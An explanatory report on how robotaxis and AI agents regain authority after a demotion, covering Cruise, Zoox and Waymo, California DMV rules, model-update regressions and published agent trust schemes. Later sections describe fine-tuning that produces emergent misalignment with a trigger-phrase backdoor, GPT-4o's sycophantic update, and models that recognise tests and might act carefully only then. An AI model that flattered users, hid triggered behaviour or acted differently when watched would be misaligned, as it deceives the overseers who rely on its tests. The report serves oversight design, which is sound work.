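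The first of these problems had a software fix. The car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to get out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a collision like this with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles. Even at a rate of one per 10 million miles, the unrepaired software had a 61% chance of driving another 5 million miles without a repeat, so simulating the accident was a much better test of the repair than more driving would have been.

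The software fix did not address Cruise's failure to fully disclose the accident. Cruise employees met regulators the day after it and played a video, but did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing that part of the video. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and paid a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

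A failure to disclose can damage a company's earlier safety record more than a software fault can. A fault raises doubts about whether the next 5 million miles will be like the last 5 million, but regulators can still believe what the company reported about the earlier miles. If the company left the worst fact out of one report, regulators also have to ask what is missing from the others. They could find out through outside audits and direct access to the logs, but not from more incident-free miles counted by the same company.

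Cruise still had its permit to test with a safety driver, but in November 2023 it stopped all its driving. It started again outside California, at a lower stage than the DMV required. In April 2024 employees began driving cars manually in Phoenix to map the roads. Cruise began supervised self-driving there in May and extended it to Dallas and Houston that summer. In September Cruise announced it would return to the San Francisco Bay Area, first with manual mapping in Sunnyvale and Mountain View and then with up to five supervised cars.

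Regulators never publicly decided how much Cruise's 5 million driverless miles still counted. The DMV did not set a mileage requirement for reinstatement, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits. On 10 December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. Cruise's technology went into driver assistance for ordinary cars. A long probation costs money without bringing in revenue, so the owner may give up before the regulator decides.

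### Pauses that ended with a software update

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, returned much faster. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas after wrongly predicting the car's movement. Zoox stopped all driverless operations, reviewed the crash, and tested and installed a software update. By early May it was driving again and had filed a recall for 270 vehicles. It did not repeat its earlier testing, so in practice the old miles still counted once the company was satisfied with the fix.

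On 8 May, an electric scooter rider hit a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move again but did not touch the rider a second time. Zoox changed the software to keep a vehicle still when a vulnerable person might be close by after a collision. The hazard was very similar to the one that led to Cruise losing its permits 19 months earlier. Even a perfect April repair would not have shown whether Zoox's vehicles could handle it.

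Waymo has often repaired its cars without stopping service. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Waymo updated the fleet over the next few weeks and filed a recall in February 2024. These returns were quick partly because the companies made the decisions themselves. NHTSA can investigate a recall and demand more, but it doesn't normally approve a software fix before the manufacturer installs it.

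A quick fix can also fail. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, including at least five after Waymo had updated the software to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo kept operating and filed a recall that December.

### Waymo loses the freeways twice

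Waymo's 2026 freeway suspension is the clearest recent test of whether a self-driving system keeps earlier credit after a fix. On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways, and the company stopped its freeway service that month. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles and kept them off freeways until they had a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall described more than a dozen such incursions and that freeway service resumed later in the year.

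On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a DMV spokesperson told KQED the new incidents happened after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May.

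This demotion was narrower than Cruise's. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, but only on freeways. Waymo still carries passengers on city streets. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The article says the company continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

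Waymo called the incidents largely isolated and said that those in construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. These figures are a good reason to let the cars stay on city streets, but weak evidence of how they handle construction zones. A car that enters a closed lane usually hits nobody, so the mistake rarely appears in crash statistics, and a million incident-free miles on open freeways wouldn't reveal it either.

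The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective actions work. Potter reports that the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By mid-November the DMV had given no date for a decision. It would be reasonable to ask for more evidence than in the spring, because the earlier repair had also seemed good enough to put the cars back on freeways.

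### What California now requires

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that raise the testing requirements and let it narrow a company's permission instead of removing it. Under the old rules, it had relied more on requests and full suspensions. In August 2023, for example, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. In 2021, the DMV swiftly withdrew Pony.ai's permit after one of its test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

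The table combines the requirements in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Stage | Cars and other light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---:|---:|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Without a driver, before public or commercial service | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
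| Before a major change to an existing service | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Makers of heavy trucks can drive up to 400,000 of each required 500,000 miles outside California, or 200,000 of the 250,000 required for a change. The conditions must be comparable to those where the trucks will work, and the company must supply the same reports that California requires for local testing. The rules have no similar provision for cars. If these rules had applied in 2024, Cruise's new miles in Arizona and Texas would not have counted towards a California permit.

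The mileage requirement is fairly easy to meet, since a car that injures someone once every 500,000 miles on average has a 90% chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department will also rely on regular reports and requests for information after it grants a permit.

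That document also explains why the DMV no longer collects counts of disengagements, the occasions on which a car leaves self-driving mode. Many were routine precautions, and the department concluded that it could learn little about safety from the counts. Companies now report system failures that force the safety driver to take over. The new measure is better, but it makes a long record harder to use because nobody can directly compare a company's old disengagements with its new failures.

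A company that already has a permit for public service needs fresh approval to:

- operate in a new area or on a new type of road
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- use a different make or model of vehicle
- change the level of automation
- change its operating days or hours
- remove a restriction, such as one on bad weather.

New software releases are not on the list, so an update that changes how every car behaves might need no new permit. By contrast, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which separately regulates robotaxi services, approved Waymo's new Ojai vehicle and the safety plan for a larger service area in August 2026, more than six months after the first filing, according to its *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026). The rules also require companies to promise updates that improve safety, so a company could not freeze its software indefinitely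 to protect its record.

The DMV can suspend, revoke or restrict a permit with 30 days' notice if, for example, a company breaks the rules, gives misleading information, ignores a request for information or creates an unreasonable risk. It can act immediately if a company misrepresents the safety of its system, uses undisclosed functions or has an open federal recall of its self-driving system. An immediate suspension for a recall covers only the affected vehicles.

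The DMV can also act immediately against an imminent hazard, which was its reason for restricting Waymo. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood that someone may suffer a severe injury before an investigation can finish. The department can then reduce the fleet, the operating area or the hours, or require a person in the vehicle.

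To regain its permission for public service, a company must tell the DMV how it has addressed the deficiencies that caused the restriction, suspension or revocation. Once satisfied, the DMV must lift the measure. The rules for testing permits also require the company to describe what it has corrected.

**The rules don't cover whether miles driven before a suspension still count afterwards**, and they set no new mileage for reinstatement. In effect, they are closest to giving credit after a fix, because a company that satisfies the DMV gets its old permit back without repeating the original test. Even a company that had to apply again might be able to reuse its miles. The 50,000 miles required for a car don't expire, although the reports of crashes and hard braking must cover the previous year. The DMV could still demand new tests before reinstating a permit, so the choice between a restart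 and full credit is largely up to the department.

### Do miles from old software still count?

Waymo's safety figures combine many software releases. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over the company's driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. They broke the results down by crash type and city, but not by release.

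Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, warns that even a one-character change to software can cause a catastrophic failure, so a company needs a rigorous analysis before it can apply evidence from the old version to the new one. As described earlier, Daniels and Tudor apply a similar standard to software in general. On this view, each release makes the miles driven on earlier versions weaker evidence unless the company can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

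If applied strictly, this standard would make some claims impossible to test by driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers. In 2025 Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, one release would have to stay in use for more than two and a half years to cover that distance.

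Waymo's researchers put more weight on how the company develops and approves its software. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes predicting a release's risk before deployment, checking the prediction against experience on the road, and building confidence over time. The pooled crash rate then measures how well the whole process works, including how well engineers catch bad releases. Waymo's claimed reduction in serious crashes has since risen from 85% to 95%. This suggests that newer releases have been at least as good as earlier ones on average, although the cities and the human benchmark have also changed.

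An average can still hide one bad release. Suppose a fleet has driven 2 million miles on each of 50 releases, with one serious crash per 5 million miles. If the latest release doubles the crash rate, the expected total for all 50 releases rises only from 20 crashes to 20.4, so the pooled rate barely changes. The latest release's own record is also too short to reveal the problem, because it still has a 45% chance of driving its 2 million miles without a serious crash, compared with 67% for a normal release.

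The pooled rate is therefore reasonable evidence of how the developer's next routine release will perform. It is much weaker evidence of how a repair will perform after a serious failure, because the developer's process did not prevent that failure and the repair may not be routine. To show that it had fixed its construction-zone problem, Waymo needed evidence from the repaired software in construction zones.

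California could make this dispute easier to settle by having companies report the miles driven on each software version. When the DMV investigates an incident, it can ask which version the car was running, but it may not know how far that version had driven, because the quarterly reports only have to give the miles driven by each vehicle. With mileage for each version, the DMV could compare it with earlier ones and decide how much of the older record to keep.

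## What changes when the demoted system is an AI agent?

Engineers who repair an AI agent often can't tell which cases the repair will affect. Most of the refund agent's behaviour comes from a language model, and nobody can read the model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. The retailer probably rents the model from a supplier, and the supplier may change it. But the retailer can easily copy the agent and run a repaired version on thousands of old requests in an afternoon, without issuing any refunds.

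### The parts of an agent

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, divide an agent into its model, the external state that its operator controls, and the protocol through which it receives tasks. A finer list is more useful for judging repairs:

- the model's weights, which come from training
- the provider's serving software, which runs the model
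- the instructions, including the agent's role and the retailer's policies
- the tools, and the permissions to use them
- the memory, such as notes on customers and earlier cases
- the surrounding code, which decides what the model sees and what happens to its output.

The serving software is easy to forget because the retailer never sees it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made its Claude models' answers worse. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In its worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A retailer using that model would have had a different agent for some of its customers, even though it had changed nothing.

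The table ranks typical repairs by how much of the earlier record they put in doubt, starting with the least.

| Repair | Cases in doubt | What the retailer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission, or add an outside check that can only block payments | Valid refunds that the agent can no longer pay | Nearly all the evidence about wrong payments |
| Fix a tool or the surrounding code | Cases that use the repaired part | The rest of the record, if the parts are really separate |
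| Correct or delete memory entries | Cases in which the agent would have read them | Most of the record |
| Rewrite the instructions | Possibly any case | As much as a rerun of old cases supports |
| Train the model further | Any case, including ones unlike the training examples | Little, until new tests support more |
| Replace the model | Every case | The records of the tools and safeguards |

Even a small repair, such as removing a permission, can change the model's behaviour more than the table suggests if the agent can see that the permission has gone. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a design in which a demoted agent no longer sees the tools it may not use. The agent therefore runs in a different configuration during probation, with a shorter list of tools than it will have after reinstatement. The retailer can avoid this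 by leaving the payment tool on the list and holding each payment for approval.

### Updates that break cases that used to work

A new model can be better on average and still fail cases that the old one got right. Researchers call these failures negative flips, a term that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined for updates to image classifiers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured them in small open-weight language models. On one set of coding problems, the old versions had each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every update.

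The rate at which upgrades introduce new errors varies widely. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. An upgrade of Google's Gemini Flash Lite improved the overall results, but the new version misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the old one had judged correctly. For an upgrade of the Qwen model, the figure was 22.6%.

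Because a language model's answers vary, one wrong answer doesn't prove that an update broke anything. Xu and Wu (2026) accounted for this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* by putting 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but the new model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%.

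With the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same test fell by 3.9 points. Almost all of the drop disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting errors. But those errors matter for a refund agent that passes its output to a payment program that expects an exact format.

If an update made the refund agent fail 5% of the cases it used to handle correctly, those failures alone would be fifty times the rate the retailer allows. The real figure should be much lower, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models found hard, and most refunds are easy. But the studies give the retailer no reason to assume it is below 1 in 1,000. Xu and Wu's definition of "reliably worse" wouldn't include a question whose success rate fell from 100% to 85%.

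The retailer also can't find the broken cases just by checking where the old agent was unsure. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence explained only some of the negative flips, and that no warning signal was best for every task and update. They showed that an operator could send risky cases back to the old version, which makes sense after a routine upgrade. After a demotion, though, the old version has the fault, so a person is a safer choice.

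Switching to a different maker's model raises the same problem. Kang and colleagues gave three models from different makers the same role description, memory and rules, then tested them on compliance decisions in 12 regulated fields. In some cases a manager pressed the agent to skip a step, or a deadline was close. Across 5,760 runs, when asked before seeing the problem, all three models answered that they would follow the rules. Their decisions under pressure differed significantly between some pairs of models but not others. The role description and memory made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two. So a repaired refund agent's assurance that it will check eligibility before paying is not useful evidence that it will.

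### Training that spreads too far, or not far enough

Engineers can also repair a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, but this can change behaviour unrelated to those examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions that weren't about code. Training on the same flawed code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples had requested flawed code for a class.

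In another version of the experiment, the flawed code appeared in training only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model later misbehaved only when that phrase was present, so an ordinary retest without it would have shown nothing wrong.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports a similar effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. However, the damage can be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

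These experiments show how far the effects of training can spread, but not how often the effects of ordinary repairs do, because no retailer would train its refund agent on deliberately harmful examples. Good examples can cause trouble too. One way of training on corrected decisions made Jiang and colleagues' service agent hand nearly every customer to a person.

Training can also change too little. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability Team Priorities Update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often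 generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A fine-tuned refund agent might therefore handle every partial return correctly after training on hundreds of them, yet still pay out on an exchange before checking eligibility. To detect this, the engineers should set aside related cases before they start the repair and never train on them. Success on the training cases is weak evidence that the repair worked more broadly, because the agent may have learned only those cases.

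### Going back to the old GPT-4o

If retraining a model is so unpredictable, restoring the previous version is attractive. OpenAI did this in April 2025, soon after users complained that its 25 April update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway.

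OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, late on 27 April, to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It didn't put that version through a new probation. An enormous number of people had already used exactly that model, so their experience still applied. But OpenAI hadn't tested the old version for flattery before releasing it either. The best evidence that it was acceptable was that it hadn't caused a similar outcry. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let such problems block a release.

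A retailer that rents its model may not be able to go back to an older version. Xu and Wu point out that suppliers retire old models on published schedules, and customers must then move to a newer one or lose access. Going back also gives up the newer model's improvements. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

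### Old habits in the agent's memory

A rollback or a new model may leave the agent's memory in place, and that memory can bring back old behaviour. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, swapped models partway through a series of connected tasks, such as buying compatible products within a budget. The new model received the old one's full history of reasoning and actions, and tended to adopt its habits. On the shopping tasks, a stronger model that inherited a weaker one's history mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the weaker model did.

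The stronger model completed an average of 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the weaker model's full history and 29.9% with a summary of it. Both figures were lower than with a history of its own. The weaker model, by contrast, completed 28.6% of its tasks with the stronger model's full history and 14.7% with a summary.

If the refund agent's notes describe cases in which it paid first and checked afterwards, a repaired version may do the same. Summarising the notes would reduce that risk but might lose useful details. The memory's format also matters. Kang and colleagues cite a test by Goyal and Ray in which records in a fixed format survived a model upgrade reliably. With compressed free-form notes, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which.

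Some changes to memory go unnoticed. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tests an upgrade that converts only half of the index an agent uses to search its memory. The retailer should save a copy of the memory and its index with each version of the agent, so that all three can be restored together.

### What the published schemes require

Companies and researchers have proposed several sets of rules for promoting and demoting agents. Weber and Taneja treat each skill separately. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) scores an agent on five aspects of its behaviour, and the scores fall if the agent is idle. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a control rule that removes independence quickly and restores it slowly. The last two proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents and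 not approved internet standards.

AWS's design has four tiers, from probation to full autonomy. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has four levels called Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article from the compliance company RuleMesh, gives more detail on the framework's demotion rules.

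| Scheme | Test for regaining authority | Waiting time | Human sign-off | After a model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | "Re-escalation requires satisfying Eq. 3 again" (the promotion test) | No fixed time | Required each time | Rejects updates that lower quality scores; no rule for authority |
| Sato | All five scores above their thresholds, none declining, at least 20 sessions | 30 days since the last "STRONGLY NEGATIVE signal" | Required each time | None; a new identity "resets its behavioral track record" |
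| Zagarella | Pass rate above a threshold for "a configurable number of consecutive evaluation cycles" | The operator chooses | None | None |
| AWS | Score above the threshold "for the entire rolling window" of 50 actions | No fixed time | None stated | Tests after changes to the prompt, configuration or tools; no stated reset of the score |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Five gates; the top two levels require a root-cause analysis and a verified repair | At least 2 weeks as Intern, 4 as Junior and 8 as Senior | Required at each level | A full reset, according to RuleMesh |

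Weber and Taneja's promotion test compares how often people correct the agent's work now with how often they did three evaluation periods earlier. The rate must have fallen and be below a fixed limit. Taken literally, a skill with no corrections in either period can't earn promotion because its rate hasn't fallen, while a demoted skill with many corrections three periods ago easily meets the requirement for a fall. The paper doesn't set the length of a period, so we can't compare the test with the retailer's 4,602 cases.

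Sato's scheme keeps most of the earlier record. The count toward the 20 sessions doesn't restart after a demotion, so an experienced agent mainly has to raise its scores and wait 30 days. But 20 sessions are so few that an agent that mishandles one session in 100 has an 82% chance of getting through them without a mistake.

Scores start at 0.5 and can rise to 1. An idle agent's score moves back towards 0.5, covering half the distance in 30 to 60 days. The draft is inconsistent about scores below 0.5. One rule forbids any score from rising without new evidence, while another has low scores recover towards 0.5. Under the second rule, a demoted agent could improve its score by staying idle.

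The draft also has an odd rule for demotion, which lets an operator automate only the mildest reductions in authority. After the most serious warning signs, a person has to approve the reduction, although the introduction suggests that this too could be automatic. An agent could therefore keep paying refunds after a serious failure until someone answers the alert.

Zagarella avoids that delay by requiring one more level of oversight for a class of action after a single failure. That oversight can then be reduced only one level at a time. The system confirms that each check used the current specification, but not which model produced the result.

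AWS's scheme discards an agent's earlier record the fastest, after only 50 new actions. This is close to a full restart, but the new probation is very short. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has a 95% chance of completing 50 without a failure. An agent in the lowest tier may only read and list records, so if the refund agent fell that far, a clean run there would provide no evidence about how it handles payments.

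The Cloud Security Alliance's framework is the slowest to restore authority. RuleMesh reports that a critical incident at any level sends an agent back to Intern. The framework lists automated refunds as a job for a Senior agent, so the refund agent would need at least six weeks to get its authority back. As a Junior, it would need to have people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. A bad agent could easily meet that threshold if reviewers approve almost everything by reflex.

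### Credit that outlives the model

In most of these schemes, an agent can keep its old score after the model behind it changes. A worked example in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) shows the risk. A faulty model update makes a network tool's recommendations deviate 60% from normal, but its trust score falls only from 100 to 82. The score drops below 70, which triggers monitoring, only after network performance worsens and another anomaly occurs.

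*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a stricter approach for individual actions. A person's approval applies to particular versions of the agent's components, rules and inputs, and lapses if any of these changes before the agent acts. The retailer could treat the agent's overall authority the same way, tying each grant of authority to a specific configuration and ending it when that configuration changes.

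Zabolotnii also objects to letting good results in one area make up for a failed check in another. In a test with 174 invented cases, a weighted risk score with its published example settings let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. A version of the score tuned afterwards did as well as a rule that required every check to pass. But on new cases written by another company's model, both let through 35 of 79 dangerous actions, because no check existed for those failures. A better rule for combining evidence can't replace a missing check, as OpenAI also found with flattery.

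### Has anyone tested these schemes?

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, by an engineer at Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes agents that repair computer networks at a major cloud provider. The agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without help, and in fewer than 5% of cases they act when no action is needed. Their authority ranges from only giving advice to acting with full independence, and they earn promotion only after sustained good results on every measure. The paper has no separate rule for agents regaining authority after a demotion, and it doesn't report how often demotions happened or how the demoted agents performed later.

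Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 requests per test and a language model as the judge. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that promoted one agent from Intern to Junior and later approved more than 95% of its recommendations. Neither case included a demotion. Sato gives only illustrative numbers, and AWS and Zagarella report no results. None of these publications shows whether its rule for return would keep out a badly repaired agent.

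### Replaying old cases

The retailer can get some of that evidence itself by running the repaired agent on the 6,000 logged requests, with a copy of the order records from the time and a simulated payment tool. The engineers can then compare the agent's decisions with the ones that reviewers judged correct.

Running each case once is enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but it doesn't reliably show which cases the repair broke. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions that had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. If the repaired agent now fails a particular request 20% of the time, one replay has a 20% chance of showing a failure, and five replays have a 67% chance of showing at least one. Toloka, a data company, ran each of 711 saved business workflows five times to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6.

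The retailer may want a language model to grade so many replays. If so, it should use the same model before and after the repair, because a new grader could make an unchanged agent look better or worse. The search-relevance models described earlier do this kind of grading, and upgrading them changed many correct judgments into wrong ones.

A replay works best when the whole request arrives at once. For conversations, engineers can use another language model to simulate the customer, but real customers may be less patient, clear or honest.

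The log may also be unrepresentative. If the old agent passed every order above $2,000 to a person, its log contains none of its own decisions on such orders. If partial returns were rare, even 6,000 cases may include only a few dozen of them. The engineers can add more such cases, but they should report those results separately.

### Running in parallel without authority

The retailer can avoid some of these problems by running the repaired agent in parallel, or shadow running. The agent receives live requests and decides what it would do, but an employee makes the actual decision. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) uses this method to monitor agents that already have some authority. In its system, savings from automation fund the parallel runs. If the results keep diverging, the agent automatically loses authority over those cases, but a person has to authorise each promotion.

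Parallel running tests the agent on current customers and the current mix of requests, and the agent's mistakes do no harm. It also partly solves the problem of tired reviewers, because an employee who decides a refund without seeing the agent's answer can't simply click to approve it. A second person then needs to review only the cases where the employee and the agent disagree.

The drawback is that employees do more work. If deciding a refund takes five minutes and approving one takes two, 4,602 parallel cases would take about 384 hours instead of 153. A compromise is to hide the agent's answer in a random tenth of the cases and use ordinary approval for the rest, which would take about 176 hours. If the agent fails in 1% of cases, the hidden tenth would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

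Unlike replayed cases, parallel cases can count towards a new clean run, because the agent made each decision on a fresh request. But parallel running still leaves some behaviour untested. The customer replies to the employee, so the agent never deals with the consequences of its own messages. People who try to cheat the retailer may also change their methods once they learn that an agent can pay without approval.

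### Models that recognise tests

A clean result means less if the agent can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently there. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Models have become much more capable since then, so the retailer should assume that its agent could notice an artificial test.

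Old dates, invented customer names and a payment tool that never fails could all reveal to a model that it is in a replay. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but passing more replays can't rule this out, since a model that is careful only during tests would pass them all. Parallel running on live requests gives fewer clues, provided that the payment tool looks the same as the real one.

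AWS's design mixes a few planted cases with known answers into real traffic. The retailer could make these harder to spot by basing them on real requests and changing one detail, such as which item the customer returned. The retailer should keep planting them after reinstatement, when the agent can pay, and intercept the payments on planted cases before any money leaves.
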